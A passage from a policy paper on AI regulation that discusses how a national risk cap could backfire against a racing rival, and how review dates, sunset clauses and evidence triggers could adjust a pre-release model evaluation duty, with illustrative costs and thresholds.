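A rival country could also undo some of the benefit. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), finds that a risk cap in the leading country lowers that country's own risk but can raise global risk if a follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader most when its models are already powerful, which gives the follower time to catch up at a dangerous stage. This scenario uses many of the same assumed inputs, so it shows how a national cap could backfire, but not how likely that is.

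### Review dates and triggers

A legislature that imposes a duty without knowing the probabilities should say in advance what would lead it to change that duty. A review clause makes officials reconsider the duty by a certain date, and a sunset clause ends it unless the legislature renews it. A trigger changes the duty when a particular event happens. Fixed dates are simple, but they may arrive before there is any new evidence. Triggers respond to evidence, but they cover only the events that the drafters anticipated.

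The example duty could combine a full review after two years, when evaluators would have tested about 48 models, with the following triggers. The numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| In one year, evaluators find three serious faults that developers had missed | The regulator may hold back a model until its developer fixes such a fault |
| A model can do most of its developer's research engineering | Evaluation must also take place before internal use |
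| Releases wait more than two days on average | The regulator must approve more evaluators or shorten the tests within 90 days |
| Evaluators find no serious missed fault in 48 models, but do find 80% of faults planted to test them | Only models with new abilities need a full evaluation |

The planted faults matter because a clean record could also mean that the evaluators are missing faults. Even with this check, by the rule of three, 48 clean results are consistent with up to about 6% of models having a fault that these evaluators would find, or 8% after allowing for the fifth of faults they miss. This remaining doubt is a reason to narrow the duty at this point rather than end it.

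Developers will try to influence the triggers, for example by arguing that a fault was not serious. The regulator should therefore define what counts as a serious fault before testing begins and let evaluators decide whether a finding meets the definition.

Drafters must also choose what happens if the legislature does nothing. With a half-month wait, wrongly keeping the duty would cost $2.1 billion a year in the safer case above, while wrongly ending it would cost $0.8 billion in the more dangerous one. That version should expire if the legislature doesn't renew it, unless officials think the dangerous case is much more likely. With a two-day wait, wrongly keeping the duty would cost $0.4 billion and wrongly ending it $2.5 billion, so that version should continue until the legislature repeals it.
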